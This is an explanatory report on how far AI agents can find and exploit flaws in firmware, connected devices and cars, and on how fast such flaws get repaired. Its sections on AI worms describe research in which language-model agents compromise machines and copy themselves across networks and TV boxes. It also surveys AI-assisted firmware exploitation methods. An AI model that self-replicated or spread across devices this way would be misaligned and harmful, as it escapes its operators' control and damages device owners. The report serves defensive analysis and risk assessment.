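An agent can attack a website with little more than the site's address, but to attack an ECU or a security camera it needs the firmware and usually the device too. For most devices, someone has to do a lot of work before an AI system has anything like the source code and running copies that Mythos Preview received in Anthropic's tests.

### From a sealed device to readable code

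Some makers post firmware on their websites, where an agent can download it. Others encrypt it or send it only to the device, so a person may have to open the case and copy the firmware from a chip. A talk for Hackfest, a Canadian security conference, describes an AI system for finding firmware flaws that starts with a person copying the firmware this way. Ordinary software then turns it into approximate source code and lists which functions call which others before a language model starts looking for flaws. The speakers say this works better than giving a model raw machine code and asking for bugs.

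Converting firmware into approximate source code doesn't recover the original names and comments, so the model has to infer what each function does. The conversion also requires knowing which processor the firmware runs on, which may mean opening a device to look at its chip.

Many small devices also have no ordinary operating system. An agent that breaks into a server can list files, read logs and run commands, as coding agents routinely do. A simple ECU runs a single program and has no file system or command line.

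### Why a copy may not run

An attacker who has a device's firmware might try to run it on an ordinary computer using an emulator, which is a program that imitates the device's processor. But firmware needs signals from sensors, motors and neighbouring chips, and without them it may wait forever or shut down with a fault. A person or an agent can write software that imitates the missing parts, but each imitation is partly a guess. If the firmware then crashes, the cause may be a bad guess rather than a flaw in the real device.

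Using real parts avoids this problem, but they may refuse to work unless they recognise one another, as the Leaf's did.

Timing is another difficulty, because ECUs exchange some messages many times a second and a false message may work only if it arrives at the right moment. A language model usually takes seconds to respond, so it can't time the messages itself. It can write a program to do so and, if the program fails, study a recording of the messages to see why. Radio attacks also need a transmitter, which somebody has to put within range.

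Failed attempts can also be expensive. Suppose one attempt in a hundred permanently ruins a device. A single device then has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of surviving 500 attempts, and an attacker who makes that many should expect to ruin about five devices. At $400 each, replacing them would cost $2,000, and someone would have to connect each replacement.

The agent may not notice when it succeeds in corrupting a device's memory. Without source code, it can't easily use AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors, and the device may keep running normally.

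### Rebuilding a video game

People who reconstruct the source code of an old video game from the finished program have a much better way to check their work. They compile each function they write with the compiler the game's developers used, then compare the result with the original. Every byte should match, and the comparison shows where any don't. An AI agent can repeat this thousands of times without human help or any risk of breaking something.

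An attacker has no finished exploit to compare his own with. A perfect reconstruction of a device's firmware would give him readable code, but he would still have to find a flaw in it and test an exploit on the device. Success with video games is therefore good evidence that AI can make sense of machine code, but weak evidence that it can break into a device.

Some firmware allows a partial check of a model's work. *Postcards From Las Vegas* (Plaskett, 2026) describes a talk on Bluetooth firmware that Veronica and Xeno Kovah gave in August at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The Bluetooth standard specifies what every device must be able to do, so certain functions must be somewhere in the firmware. The Kovahs had a language model use these functions as reference points while working through the code. They compared its results with known answers and used the comparison to improve their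 instructions.

Carmakers don't publish a similar guide to most of the messages on their CAN buses. Each company chooses its own messages, which is why Miller and Valasek needed a year to learn the ones used in two cars.

### A week with a 3D printer

In *Never gonna print you up!*, Dixken (2026) describes spending a week in August trying to break into his own 3D printer, a Prusa MK4S. He used Claude Opus 4.8 and a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to make it fail. His 14 findings covered about 23 separate defects. He also built an exploit chain that let him run his own code on the printer's main controller over the network and show a frame from a Rick Astley video on its screen.

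Dixken works with databases and cloud systems and does security research as a hobby. He had years of practice with capture-the-flag puzzles and had found flaws in web applications, but firmware was fairly new to him. He had never written code in the low-level language of the printer's processor and says he never had to.

He still made important decisions. He chose to start with the files that tell the printer what to print and with the manufacturer's online service, because attackers usually look first at places where a program accepts outside data. He also owned the printer, so he didn't have to gain access to someone else's.

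The printer was running firmware that Prusa had signed, but as with the Leaf, signing didn't stop an attacker from exploiting mistakes in the code. Prusa publishes the source code of its printer firmware, which makes it easier to study, an advantage the Leaf researchers didn't have. Prusa fixed all of the flaws before Dixken published his account.

Taking over a 3D printer's main controller is more like reaching a car's driving controls than hacking a website is, because the printer has motors and a hot nozzle. But a car divides control of its hardware among many computers. Someone who took over its infotainment system in a week might still need months to get past the gateway and work out how to operate the brakes.

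### Experts with AI tools

Larry Pesce had analysed connected devices by hand for more than 25 years before he built an AI agent to do it. The agent found an undisclosed flaw in a company's product within hours of receiving the firmware, according to the August 2026 programme of IoT Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to connected devices. Pesce had trouble convincing the company that the flaw was real, because his evidence was that an LLM had read its code.

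Those hours don't include the time Pesce spent building the agent. He gave it written playbooks on how to approach a device, so it drew on his experience. Someone without that experience could probably reuse the playbooks, much as the amateur hacker in Addis Ababa got into companies using vague requests.

Another speaker, Andrew Bellini, demonstrated a tool that lets AI agents help analyse firmware, and equipment that gives them direct access to devices on his workbench. Once a person has connected a device, an agent with such equipment can run some of the experiments that Miller and Valasek had to run themselves. Bellini also discussed which tasks were still better done by hand.

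Encryption can slow this work without preventing it. Nozomi Networks, a company that protects industrial systems, ran a workshop at IoT Village on recovering a camera maker's encrypted firmware. The method didn't require the hardware, because the maker had left enough publicly available clues. In November 2026, Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset* reported that the company's AI-assisted tools had helped it get from encrypted firmware to a remote takeover that required no action by the victim. This indicates that AI can help before a person has unpacked the firmware, although the company's researchers directed the work.

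The security company Bishop Fox asked Claude to break a protected firmware format. Claude had the necessary knowledge of mathematics and encryption, but it didn't recognise when it was stuck and should try something else. A researcher got it unstuck by asking one well-chosen question.

Asking one question takes very little time compared with days of hands-on work, but it means the attack was not autonomous. Bishop Fox also knew that a solution existed, because its researcher had already broken the format. An attacker facing an unfamiliar device wouldn't know this, and might give up too early or waste weeks on an impossible problem. Bishop Fox stresses that the experiment reproduced an earlier result and was not an original discovery.

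### Working on many devices at once

OrangeCon's *0days on a Shoestring* (2026), a conference talk from June, describes how one engineer built a system for finding and exploiting flaws in networked consumer electronics. It took only a few months, with a lot of help from AI, and the finished system is only "semi-autonomous". The speaker says that anyone can point Claude at a device and ask for zero-days, but that this will probably give poor results and won't scale to, say, 20 devices at once.

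Ta-Lun Yen proposed another method for finding firmware flaws with language models at the Black Hat conference in August. Plaskett, who works at the security company NCC Group, attended the talk and writes that Yen explained the method's strengths and weaknesses. Plaskett had run into some of the same problems when using language models on connected devices. His account is evidence that professionals now work this way, but he gives no figures for devices or confirmed flaws, so it is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

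Plaskett's team has used AI agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities, both with and without human involvement. He doesn't say whether the work without human involvement included firmware.

These examples also favour success, because Pesce, Dixken and Nozomi Networks each presented a device that they had managed to break into.

### Planted flaws in car code

In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich tested AI on code written to resemble a car's. They wrote nine electronic control unit (ECU) modules, including a gateway, an update installer and a program that combines data from driver-assistance sensors. They planted 47 flaws in these modules and wrote two more without any.

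The CyberLLM system first uses fixed rules to search the code for patterns that often indicate a flaw. It then gives the results and the code to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which checks and extends the findings. Finally, CyberLLM prompts GPT-4o again to look for anything it missed.

| Programming language | Planted flaws | Found by fixed rules | Found with GPT-4o as well |
|---|---|---|---|
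| C | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| C++ | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| Rust | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 47 | 16 (34%) | 33 (about 70%) |

The model helped most with mistakes with no obvious pattern, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once. It raised the number of medium-severity flaws found from three to about eight out of 11. Most of the flaws CyberLLM still missed were also of this kind.

CyberLLM made no false reports on the two modules without flaws, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy. Two modules is a small sample, and the researchers didn't count unmatched reports on the other nine as errors. They also counted a flaw as found if CyberLLM reported something within three lines of it, even if the report named the wrong type of flaw.

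The score may also be too high because the researchers improved the system while testing it on the same code. An early version found 25.5% of the flaws. Adding rules for more programming languages raised this to 55.3%, and the second request to the model raised it to about 70%. A system adjusted this way will probably do worse on code it hasn't seen. But GPT-4o is far behind current models, which would probably find more flaws.

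CyberLLM can also plan an attack that combines up to three flaws and write a harmless demonstration script for each part. The researchers never ran these scripts, so the experiment tested only the system's ability to find flaws. It provides no evidence that the system can build a working exploit or get a message to a car's brakes.

### Why a production car would be harder

CyberLLM could read the source code of all nine modules. An attacker with a real ECU would first have to extract its firmware and make it readable.

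The nine modules also contained about five flaws each, so CyberLLM had plenty to find in a small amount of code. A car has around 200 million lines of code, and a system that made only one false report per 10,000 lines would make 20,000 false reports about one car. An agent could discard many of these by trying to trigger each reported flaw, as Forescout's did on OpenNDS, but it would need a running copy of the right component.

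Planted flaws can also differ from the ones that matter in real cars. Most of the flaws in the 2011 university study occurred where two companies' code met. The Munich test was unlikely to include flaws of this kind, because one group of researchers wrote all of its modules.

The test is more like a carmaker checking its own code, which is closer to CyberLLM's main purpose. The system is meant to repair flaws as well as find them, and a separate check must approve each action before it runs.

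### Two AI worms

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another without anyone directing it. Traditional worms carry fixed exploits and fail on machines where those don't work. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encounters. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. Anyone can download the model, so no AI company can cut off the worm's access to it.

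The researchers, some of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and small connected devices. They ran 15 seven-day experiments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the worm spread through common weaknesses of the kind found in real companies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm on average found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained extensive control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network.

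The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. Being able to use newly announced flaws makes it more dangerous than a worm limited to its original exploits. The three flaws were not zero-days, though, because somebody had already found and described them.

Cameras and similar devices are too weak to run a language model. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, explains that stronger machines infected by the worm did the reasoning for them. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to infect half the network, according to Gizmodo's *A fundamentally new threat*.

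Anthropic published its own research on 12 October 2026. It warned that small AI models might be only "months away" from being able to copy themselves across smart ovens, televisions and vacuum cleaners, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. The experiments mostly used cheap TV boxes. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives the main results:

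| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Install a language model on a new device | Succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware |
| GLM-5.2 | Spread through a simulated network of eight devices | Reached all eight in four of five attempts |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | Run across several TV boxes at once | Ran across 15 boxes |

The last result matters because a model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, is too big for one box's memory. Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* that each box had only 4 gigabytes. The model takes up about 13 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, but 15 boxes have 60 gigabytes between them.

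The agents also got better when they could use information from earlier attempts. Qwen's success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from about 45% in early generations of the worm to 84% in later ones. Letting Qwen consult the much stronger Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference.

But the researchers had made the devices very easy to break into. Anyone could administer them remotely without a password, so the agents mainly had to install and configure software. The experiments didn't produce a fully autonomous worm that spread reliably. Anthropic tested part of the last of the six steps, repeating an attack across many devices, after removing most of the difficulty of finding a flaw and building an exploit.

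### Small enough to spread, good enough to hack

A worm that carries its own model has to be small, which limits how well it can hack. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says a model as powerful as Mythos can't currently spread by copying itself because it requires too many resources. Other experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would look suspicious.

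The smaller models that Anthropic tested avoid much of this problem, but may not be able to find new flaws. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a method for finding these flaws, known as zero-days, in source code. The method worked with several large models, but a small version of Qwen 3.5, from the same family as one of the models Anthropic tested, couldn't carry it out.

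Small models are improving, though. According to Red Code, Anthropic expects models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to be able to self-replicate reliably on such hardware by the end of 2026. This forecast is an extrapolation from past progress, and it is about self-replication, which requires less skill than finding zero-days in a car.

Anthropic's worm would also be slow. Red Code reports that preparing devices to run a model took an estimated 28 to 51 hours with Qwen and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. If every infected device infected one more every 28 to 51 hours, one device would become about a thousand in 12 to 21 days. That leaves time to notice the worm, but the extra time helps little if nobody is monitoring the devices, and few people monitor devices such as televisions.

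### What this means for cars and drones

On 23 October, Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* discussed how AI worms could threaten cars and drones. The title quotes a cybersecurity expert, whose warning is reasonable because people have shown since 2010 that someone who controls a car's network can affect how it drives. But the warning is a projection, and the experiments that prompted the worry were on TV boxes and a laboratory network.

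To make a car swerve, a worm would also have to get into the car, past the gateway and into the steering. The Toronto worm used common weaknesses in ordinary computers, such as weak passwords on Windows machines, which don't help with any of these steps.

An AI worm might not be the best tool for attacking a fleet of cars. Its advantage is that it can adapt to different machines, but cars of the same model often share the same software. Once an attacker has an exploit that works on one of them, they could use an ordinary worm like the one Valasek and Miller warned about in 2015. It would be smaller and probably much faster, since it wouldn't have to reason about each car.

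Axios' *Hackers are coming for AI in the physical world* (February 2026) reported a warning from Tomer Weingarten, the head of the security company SentinelOne, that the AI models in self-driving cars and humanoid robots would become prime targets within a year. His company sells protection against attacks, which gives him expertise but also a reason to emphasise the danger. He was talking about attacks on AI systems, which people could carry out without using AI.

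*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a small survey of forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. The estimates are very uncertain, and because they cover worms in general, they don't indicate how likely an attack on cars is.

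### Will cheap exploits reach almost every device?

Attackers have usually concentrated on valuable targets because a serious attack takes much time and skill. On their blog, CleverHans, the Toronto researchers argue that cheap AI will change this, making every machine on the internet a potential target, if only as a base for the next attack. Anthropic similarly wrote in a September 2026 report, quoted by CyberScoop, that "security through obscurity" no longer works, meaning that a device isn't safe just because few people know how it works.

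For ordinary software, prices support this argument. In APNIC's test, investigating a moderately sized program used about 10 million tokens and cost around $30 with Claude Sonnet or $150 with Claude Opus. Heelan expects an attacker's AI budget to become the main limit on such work, but only where the agent has a suitable environment and tools and needs no human help.

Devices often don't meet those conditions at first. Suppose a person needs one week to extract a device's firmware and build a test bench, and four more to find a flaw and write an exploit. If AI did the last four weeks' work instantly, the attack would take one week instead of five, and AI couldn't shorten it further without also helping with the hardware.

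Some of the work in that first week only has to be done once, as with the published method for decrypting Alpine's firmware. Many products also share software. At IoT Village, Weihan Goh described a single firmware flaw that affected more than 70 models of industrial sensor from one company. An attacker can therefore attack a large share of devices without taking every one apart.

Obscurity probably protects devices less than it once did. An unusual processor used to keep out people who had never worked with it, but Dixken's inexperience with his printer's processor didn't stop him. Secret keys and properly checked signatures, by contrast, don't depend on the attacker's ignorance of how the device works.

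AI agents seem likely to produce cheap exploits soon for many poorly protected cameras, routers and home appliances, especially those with firmware that is easy to download. The claim that they could hack "almost every connected device" is much stronger, and to test it, researchers would have to give agents a random selection of devices and report every failure. The known successes are on devices that researchers picked themselves. Even with a working exploit, an attacker still needs a way to reach the devices in other people's homes.

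Whether an AI system could hack a car on its own may depend on the component. The Pwn2Own results suggest that infotainment systems and chargers resemble other consumer electronics. An exploit for the driving controls requires more hardware, more testing and knowledge of the messages a particular car model uses.

The need for physical work protects rare car models more than popular ones. A group that spent $100,000 on parts, test benches and technicians would spend 20 cents per car on a model with 500,000 cars on the road, but $100 per car on a model with only 1,000. An attacker who wanted to affect as many cars as possible would therefore have good reason to pay people for the hardware work on a popular model and leave the rest to AI.

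## How quickly vehicle flaws are repaired and how much damage an attack could do

An exploit for a popular car keeps working until somebody repairs the flaw, either in the cars or in the servers that control them. The repair can take from two hours to more than a year, depending on where the flaw is.

### From two hours to eighteen months

Shah and Curry report that in 2026 both carmakers repaired their login servers within about two hours and replaced the affected passwords and keys. Subaru took about 16 hours in 2024. Curry sent his report just before midnight, Subaru's team answered at 7:40 the next morning, and the attack no longer worked by 4 p.m. Owners didn't have to do anything in either case, because repairing a server protects every car that connects to it.

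Repairs inside the car are slower, and the slowest in this table was to an anti-theft device that dealers had added.

| Case | Where the flaw was | From first report to fix | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two carmakers, 2026 | Servers | About 2 hours | Nothing |
| Subaru, 2024 | Servers | About 16 hours | Nothing |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Car | Within 10 days | Let the car install an update sent over the air |
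| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Car | About 9 months | Install the fix themselves or visit a dealer |
| KARR anti-theft device, 2026 | Device added by a dealer | About 18 months | Install an update through a phone app |

The nine months given for the Jeep somewhat overstate the delay, because Fiat Chrysler learned only in the last two that the car could be reached nationwide over the mobile network. Sprint's block also shows that a network operator can sometimes protect unrepaired cars.

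The repair times in the table start when someone reports the flaw, which an attacker wouldn't do. The carmaker would first have to notice the attack, and when Curry unlocked his friend's Subaru, she received no alert. Even a two-hour repair might then come too late, because an attacker who sent ten commands a second could reach 72,000 cars in that time.

Some cars are harder to repair than a server, even though updates sent over the air spare owners a trip to the dealer. Upstream, which sells security monitoring for vehicles, gives several reasons in *The Reality Check of AI-Turbocharged Vulnerabilities*. A carmaker may have to support several generations of ECUs, parts whose software belongs to a supplier, versions for different regions, software that regulators have approved, and systems that have been in production for 10 to 15 years. One flaw may therefore need many separate fixes. Update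 systems can also be attacked, and Kaspersky's researchers used one to put altered firmware on a telematics unit.

### A device that owners may not know they have

Some car dealers fit anti-theft devices that owners can control from a phone over Bluetooth. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined six of these products in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* and found critical flaws in three. The most widespread was KARR, which dealers in Southern California have installed since 2017, mostly in Hondas, Toyotas, Mazdas, Fords and Jeeps.

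An attacker within about five yards of a car could lock or unlock its doors and stop the engine from starting, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. The anti-theft device can't stop an engine already running. A thief who got in this way would still need a locksmith's tools to drive off.

All KARR devices used the same secret key, so once the researchers worked it out, they could open every car with a KARR device. NHTSA advises against sharing a key across devices. The researchers first identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles and later raised the estimate to at least 2.2 million. Several hundred thousand of them have since been resold elsewhere in the United States, in Canada and as far away as Japan.

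The project began in 2018, when members of the group were looking for the devices that criminals hide in petrol pumps to copy bank cards and happened to pick up Bluetooth signals they didn't recognise. They told KARR about the flaws on 21 January 2025. The company took some first steps soon afterwards, but didn't release the firmware update for all affected vehicles until 20 July 2026.

Many owners don't know they need the update. Dealers use the device to track their stock, then offer it to the buyer as a paid extra. If the buyer declines, the device stays active in the car. Someone who bought the car second-hand may never have heard of it, although many of the cars have a sticker on the driver's window. The owner has to find out about the problem, download an app and install the update. The alternative is to have someone open the dashboard and cut and reconnect wires that run into the ignition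 system.

The carmakers can't easily help, because the device isn't theirs and they may not know which cars have it. If half the owners installed the update, which seems optimistic, more than a million cars would remain vulnerable. The other three products had robust security, so a device can control a car by Bluetooth without these flaws. The researchers suggest requiring someone to press a button inside the car before such a device accepts a new phone.

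### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks people searching for flaws with AI account for most of what the company is seeing.

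Anthropic publishes figures on what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. Most of the totals below are from Anthropic (2026), as of 2 November. The last row is from the company's public ledger of individual findings.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
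| Repaired since the report | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

People have quoted each of the last two numbers as the total number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that developers have received. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger total includes every flaw that developers repaired after Anthropic reported it, even if they never replied. Developers had therefore fixed about 4% of the reported flaws by the smaller total and 12% by the larger.

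The gap between findings and fixes was still growing. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and strongly criticizes the project. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's model and fix without an announcement.

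Some unrepaired findings are not real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to developers and warns that some may be false. The developers of curl later reviewed 34 more of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine. Each false report takes developer time that could have gone into a repair. Anthropic's *glasswing initial update* also describes people as the bottleneck, because they have to check the findings, report them, and design and distribute the fixes.

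Like the organisers of Pwn2Own Automotive, Anthropic gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 this period would fall to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so 90 days of secrecy no longer protects anyone. KARR, by comparison, needed 545 days to repair its flaw. Anthropic says it will agree a separate timetable with the maker where software is hard to update, and many ECUs surely qualify. But a criminal whose own model has found the same flaw could exploit it before the repair is ready.

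### Why few exploited flaws can still mean high risk for cars

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. In the first half of 2026, 495 flaws showed signs of exploitation for the first time, equal to about 1.4% of the number published in that period, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The share was 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws found by AI tools were exploited at a similar rate, 14 of 1,061.

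The percentage fell because the number of published flaws grew while attackers were about as active as before. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years. But a separate count by Google found 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026).

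Even a low chance of exploitation per flaw adds up for a product with a lot of software. If a carmaker's vehicles had 100 published flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers would use at least one would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. A flaw's importance also depends on how many cars share it. The KARR flaw affected at least 2.2 million vehicles but would count as one entry among 100,000 in such statistics. Flaws in a carmaker's own servers often don't appear in the statistics.

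The slow repairs matter most. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A phone that updates itself within two weeks would be fixed well before an attack on day 80, while a car waiting for its next service might still have the flaw.

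Publishing a fix can make this worse, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Google's researchers think criminals increasingly use AI for this work, which may be easier than finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic, which studied how much AI speeds up such exploits, notes that much of the real harm comes from flaws that are already public but repaired on only some devices. A fleet of cars is in this position during a recall.

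### What attackers have wanted from cars

No malicious remote attack on the driving controls of a moving car is publicly known. Researchers carried out the attacks on the Jeep, the Teslas and the Leaf. In *The Trajectory of Automotive Cybersecurity and the Role of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity says confirmed incidents are still mostly theft and chip tuning (altering the engine's control software, typically for more power).

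Investigators could have missed an attack, because a car that swerves off the road looks much the same whether a hacker or a tired driver is responsible. But an attack on many cars at once would be hard to miss.

Money probably explains much of this. A thief who unlocks a car can sell it or its contents. Someone who makes a stranger's car crash gets nothing he can sell, and the police will search much harder for him. He would also have to get past the gateway, a difficult step that a thief can skip.

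Criminals who want larger sums can attack the company instead. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounted for 44% of publicly reported incidents in the car and mobility industry in 2025, and the number of ransomware attacks had doubled in a year, according to Auto-ISAC's *The AI Awakening of Automotive Cybersecurity* (2026), the announcement of a talk by an Upstream executive. These attacks require no knowledge of cars, and a carmaker has a strong reason to pay because it loses money every day that its factories or dealers can't work.

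A criminal could combine the two by disabling customers' cars and demanding that the manufacturer pay to release them. If the manufacturer could shut the criminal out of its servers within two hours, he would have little to bargain with. Changes to the cars' own firmware would be much harder to undo.

These motives may not apply to a government at war or a terrorist group, which might want the damage itself. So far, such an attacker would have needed a team with rare skills. If AI did most of that team's work, more people could carry out attacks that make no money.

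### If many cars stopped at once

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019), physicists at Georgia Tech and an engineer at a private company estimated what an attack on connected cars could do to a city. They assumed that randomly selected cars stopped on the road at the same moment and stayed there while other drivers tried to get around them. They didn't examine how attackers would gain access to the cars.

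The first simulations covered a three-lane road with different amounts of traffic and different shares of disabled cars. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of them and moved much more slowly in the rest. The result depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how many other cars were using the road. Disabled cars block the road by themselves when there is one in every lane and they are too close together for another car to pass between them.

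The researchers could therefore calculate the risk without simulating each driver. They assumed that two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block the way if their centres are less than 14 metres apart. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, a randomly placed pair has about a 2.8% chance of being that close. Six disabled cars in each lane make 36 possible pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972³⁶, or about 36%. The road therefore closes about 64% of the time, even though the 12 disabled cars make up less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

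For a road with ℓ lanes and *n* disabled cars in each, the probability of a complete blockage is:

1 − (1 − *p*^(ℓ−1))^(*n*^ℓ)

With six disabled cars per lane, adding a third lane reduces the chance of a blockage on a kilometre of road from about 64% to 15%. The formula was also accurate when the researchers applied it to recorded positions of real drivers.

They then used it on a map of Manhattan, closing each street at random with the probability for its length and number of lanes.

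| Disabled cars per kilometre of lane | Effect on Manhattan |
|---|---|
| Below about 10 | Small areas lose their connection to the rest |
| About 13 | The street network breaks into separate pieces |
| Above about 20 | Almost every street closes |

At 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, drivers can no longer cross Manhattan, and many people lose access to hospitals and fire stations. That is about 10% of all the cars that would fit on its streets, or about 30% of the cars there in medium traffic. Smaller attacks can still do serious local harm. With about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95% of streets stayed connected on average, but in one simulation over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park closed.

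Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that disabling the cars of any one of them during rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up New York City's road network. For two manufacturers, the chance was above 95%.

These results depend on strong assumptions, namely that every affected car is connected and stops almost at once, that nobody pushes a car to the kerb or drives over a pavement to get past, and that a single disabled car closes a one-lane street. But the street calculation leaves out crashes and the queues that would build up behind the blockages, so it could also understate the disruption.

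Nobody has demonstrated the attack that the simulation starts with. Shah and Curry could start and stop engines through the owner's app, but didn't report stopping a car in traffic, and the KARR device can act only before the engine starts. If two million cars wouldn't start in the morning, many people couldn't get to work, but most of the cars would be in driveways and car parks, where they wouldn't delay an ambulance.

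The researchers also suggest splitting a city's cars between separate communication networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city's road network. A carmaker could get some of the same benefit by dividing its fleet between separate servers with separate passwords. By contrast, the two unnamed carmakers in 2026 both relied on the same commercial login software.

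### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires a national authority to certify a carmaker's procedures for assessing risks, testing its vehicles, managing suppliers, and detecting and responding to attacks on cars it has already sold. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority must also approve each type of vehicle, after the carmaker shows that it has identified and addressed the risks to that type.

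The regulation requires carmakers to consider attacks on the servers that communicate with their cars, as well as attacks on the cars themselves. Carmakers must also report on their monitoring at least once a year. But the regulation sets no fixed deadline for repairing a flaw. It requires only a response within "a reasonable timeframe", which might include both two hours and nine months.

The European Union has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan applies it too, but the United States doesn't, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A carmaker that sells the same model in Europe and America may well build both to the European standard, though. Cars already on the road before these dates don't have to meet the regulation. It wouldn't have done much about KARR even in a country that applies it, because dealers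 added the device after the cars had left the factory.

One specialist in Automotive IQ's *Top 20 Voices in Automotive Cybersecurity* treats compliance with the regulation as a baseline. The specialist points to the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress that would require manufacturers to document that their automated driving systems are secure by design.

### How vehicle security specialists responded to AI

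Mobility Engineering's *AI Excites and Scares Cybersecurity Professionals at WCX* reports that at WCX, a car engineering conference, in 2026, John Krzeszewski of Brunswick said anyone in cybersecurity who wasn't nervous about Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview should be. He predicted many more attacks. Louis Nguyen of the engineering company FEV expected AI agents to give attackers with only a basic knowledge of cars the expertise they had lacked. The amateur who broke into 14 companies is an example of this outside the car industry.

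The panel also discussed carmakers' shift to "software-defined" cars, in which a few powerful computers replace many small ones. Wills Frantz of Ford said this design exposes more of the car to an attacker, including the driver-assistance systems, but also gives the manufacturer stronger control than it has over the mix of parts in today's cars. Hojun Choi of Hyundai added that manufacturers can send critical fixes to such cars over the air.

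Victor Murray of the Southwest Research Institute knew of 400 attacks on vehicles, which he called an "incredibly small number" compared with the millions of cars produced. He expected attacks to rise steeply as cars come to resemble ordinary servers, which many more attackers understand. He still thought this change in design would be good for security overall, because defences would improve and engineers would have fewer places to protect.

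Weimerskirch also sees AI helping both attackers and carmakers. It could make attacks cheap enough to be worth trying on targets that criminals used to ignore, and help carmakers find flaws and detect attacks across a whole fleet. He says carmakers will need to update the filters in their vehicles automatically within minutes, and distribute software updates in hours instead of months.

Filters are probably easier to deploy than software updates, since a rule that blocks a suspicious message is small and the carmaker can withdraw it. Sending new brake software to a million cars within hours would leave very little time for testing, and a mistake in the software could cause the crashes the update was meant to prevent.
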